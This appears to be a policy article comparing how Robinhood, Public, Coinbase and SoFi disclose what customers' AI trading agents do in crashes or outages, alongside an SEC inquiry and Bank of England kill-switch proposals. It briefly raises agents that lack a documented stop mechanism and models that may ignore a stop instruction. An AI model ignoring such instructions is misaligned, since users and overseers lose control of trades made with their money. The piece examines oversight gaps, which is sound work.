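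Robinhood warns on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, that AI-driven strategies may perform poorly in some market conditions and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". It adds that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents" and that customers must make sure their agent works as intended. For problems with the AI platform, Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* refers customers to that platform's own documentation. Neither page specifies any market conditions in which the agent will stop, or what it will do if the model behind it goes offline.

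Robinhood does offer one protection by having customers, by default, review each trade before the agent places it. In effect, the agent defers to the customer in calm markets as well as in a crash. If the customer is asleep when the market falls, the agent can neither buy nor sell. Customers can also let the agent trade without approval, and a planned feature called Agent Loops would let it research and trade continuously.

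Public, another brokerage app, has a more restricted design. Its AI translates a customer's written instructions into a set of recurring or conditional transactions, which the customer confirms once. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the agent then runs until the customer or the company pauses or ends it. Public will not alert the customer before a transaction and doesn't guarantee a particular time or price. If something goes wrong, the customer has an "obligation to take immediate action to limit any losses". The customer also bears the risk if missing or incorrect data trigger a transaction or prevent one.

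These terms are harsh, but they are clearer than Robinhood's. A customer who reads them knows that the agent will carry on in a crash, and can decide whether to watch it or buy something else. But a later clause creates uncertainty by allowing Public to suspend the service at any time without notice. Suppose a customer has told the agent to sell a share if it falls 10%. If Public suspends the service when the share is down 6%, the customer may do nothing, believing the agent will still sell.

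Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, a four-page summary of the seven-page agreement, repeats that the agent runs until someone stops it. But it omits the right to suspend the service without notice, the clause most like the one behind the Betterment pause. It also omits the limits on compensation, which for many claims include a cap equal to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months.

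Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, began letting customers connect their own agents in June 2026. Customers can confine the agent to a separate portfolio, and the company promised they would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size. The launch post does not mention outages or market halts. One of its examples is an agent that places buy orders as the market falls by 5%, 10% and 15%.

Coinbase also has an in-app adviser, which is registered with the SEC and must act in clients' best interest. According to Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the adviser makes recommendations that clients must carry out themselves. It does not monitor their accounts, but it periodically reviews the language model's output. The best-interest duty therefore covers advice from a program that cannot trade by itself, whereas customers supply their own agents for trading.

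SoFi, an online bank and broker, took a different approach with Composer, which uses AI to help customers write rules and then follows them automatically. A customer can describe a strategy that moves out of technology shares when the market weakens, and test it on past prices before turning it on. Such a rule comes closest to a declared fallback, because the customer can read the trigger and the action. But the test covers only past markets, and customers can copy any of more than 2,000 strategies from other users, which could bring back the problem of shared thresholds. SoFi did not explain in its launch announcement what the program does when price data stops arriving.

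| Service | Who decides on each trade | What customers learn about abrupt changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robinhood | The customer's agent, with approval by default | Strategies may do badly and be hard to stop |
| Public | Instructions that the customer has confirmed | The agent carries on until someone stops it |
| Coinbase | The customer's agent, within its permissions | Nothing in the launch post |
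| SoFi's Composer | Fixed rules that the customer has chosen | Whatever the customer's own rules specify |

SoFi and Coinbase may cover more in their full customer terms than in these announcements. But a customer comparing the four services could not tell from these documents which agent would stop first in a crash.

### Agents outside finance

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which researchers from several universities published in February 2026, compared public information about 30 widely used agents for chatting, browsing the web and automating office work. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. A few agents that act on their own had no documented way for users to stop them.

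Some of these companies may run tests they do not publish, and some agents may have undocumented stop buttons. The Index also describes agents as they were in 2025. But it suggests that financial firms are no worse than others. A stop button is only a small part of a fallback, because the user has to notice the problem and press it, and a declared fallback is most useful when nobody is watching the agent.

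### Questions from Congress

On 23 June 2026, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman and other Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about AI agents that trade for ordinary investors (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They argued that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear whether brokers, AI developers or investors are legally responsible. They also noted that the developers have so far "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework".

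The letter contains 13 questions. Several concern the missing duties directly:

- Does a customer's choice of a third-party agent reduce the broker's own obligations?
- When would an agent or its developer have to register as a broker or adviser?
- Would those who provide or control the agents have to act in the user's best interest?

Another question in the letter is whether the SEC has required or recommended approval procedures, transaction logs, or limits on funding, positions or order sizes. The list does not include a rule for what the agent does in a crash, although the letter includes a question about whether similar agents could herd and make a crash worse.

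The members asked for answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have published a reply by early December. Meanwhile, its director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). That may help a robo-adviser, which can start from the 2017 suggestions, but it is less helpful to a broker that describes its agent accounts as self-directed and claims not to give advice. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on Robinhood's launch, argues that questions of responsibility and supervision become immediate once an assistant can trade.

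### The Bank of England's kill switches

British regulators have gone further in discussing a remedy, though mainly to protect the market as a whole. In April 2026 the Bank of England told members of Parliament that it was simulating AI risks, including herding by trading agents. It rejected their charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

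In her 29 June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI abilities seemed to be advancing faster than before and that central banks should expect more surprises. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, she has also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is probably unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything they do. Robinhood's default relies on that kind of human check.

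Press accounts differ on the kill switches she described. Banking Exchange reported that firms could use them to halt their own AI-driven activity. According to Computer Weekly, officials are considering guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

If each firm had its own switch, firms could withdraw from the market at different times, as they did in the Flash Crash. A market-wide switch could avoid this. If it applied only to AI trading, the authorities would first have to know which orders came from agents, and people trading by hand could still sell while agents' users could not. With either kind of switch, users would need to know beforehand who can trigger it, what happens to their open orders, and whether they can still trade by hand.

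In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. It also warned that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers. An outage at one AI company could therefore stop agents at many brokers at once, whatever fallback each broker has promised.

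### Three parties and no duty

When a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account, the model's maker, the platform and the customer each control part of what happens in a crash. Robinhood's help pages include a sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. If the stock then fell 2% a day for 20 trading days, an agent following that instruction would spend $2,000 on shares worth about $1,660 at the end, and nobody would have broken a promise.

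The customer could have added a limit, such as "after five purchases, stop and ask me". Only the customer knows how much they can afford to lose, but they cannot ensure that the model follows the limit. They may also not notice that the original instruction leaves unclear whether the agent should buy once or several times if the price crosses the 2% line repeatedly in one day.

The model's maker has the test results and could tell customers how often the model ignores a stop instruction, or what happens to a running task if the service fails or switches to another model. But it doesn't know whether the money in the account is spare or needed for next month's rent, and it doesn't control the broker's systems.

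The platform is in the best position to enforce a halt, because every order passes through it. Robinhood could refuse agents' buy orders once the S&P 500 has fallen 5%, while still letting customers buy by hand. Its disclaimer does not prevent this, because it would not need to supervise anyone's agent. A stronger objection is that customers with self-directed accounts may want to buy when prices are low, and did not ask the broker to protect them. The platform could address this by making the halt optional.

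For now, each party can leave planning for a crash to the others. Robinhood and Public assign responsibility to the customer, and the customer may assume that a well-known AI company or a registered broker has a plan. A rule modelled on FINRA's margin warning could close much of this gap without forcing anyone to build a particular fallback. Before a customer connects an agent, the platform would have to state what it will do with the agent's orders in a market crash, in an outage and after a loss of contact with the model. The platform could state that it will do nothing and that the agent will carry on until the customer stops it, as long as the customer saw this before the agent's first trade.
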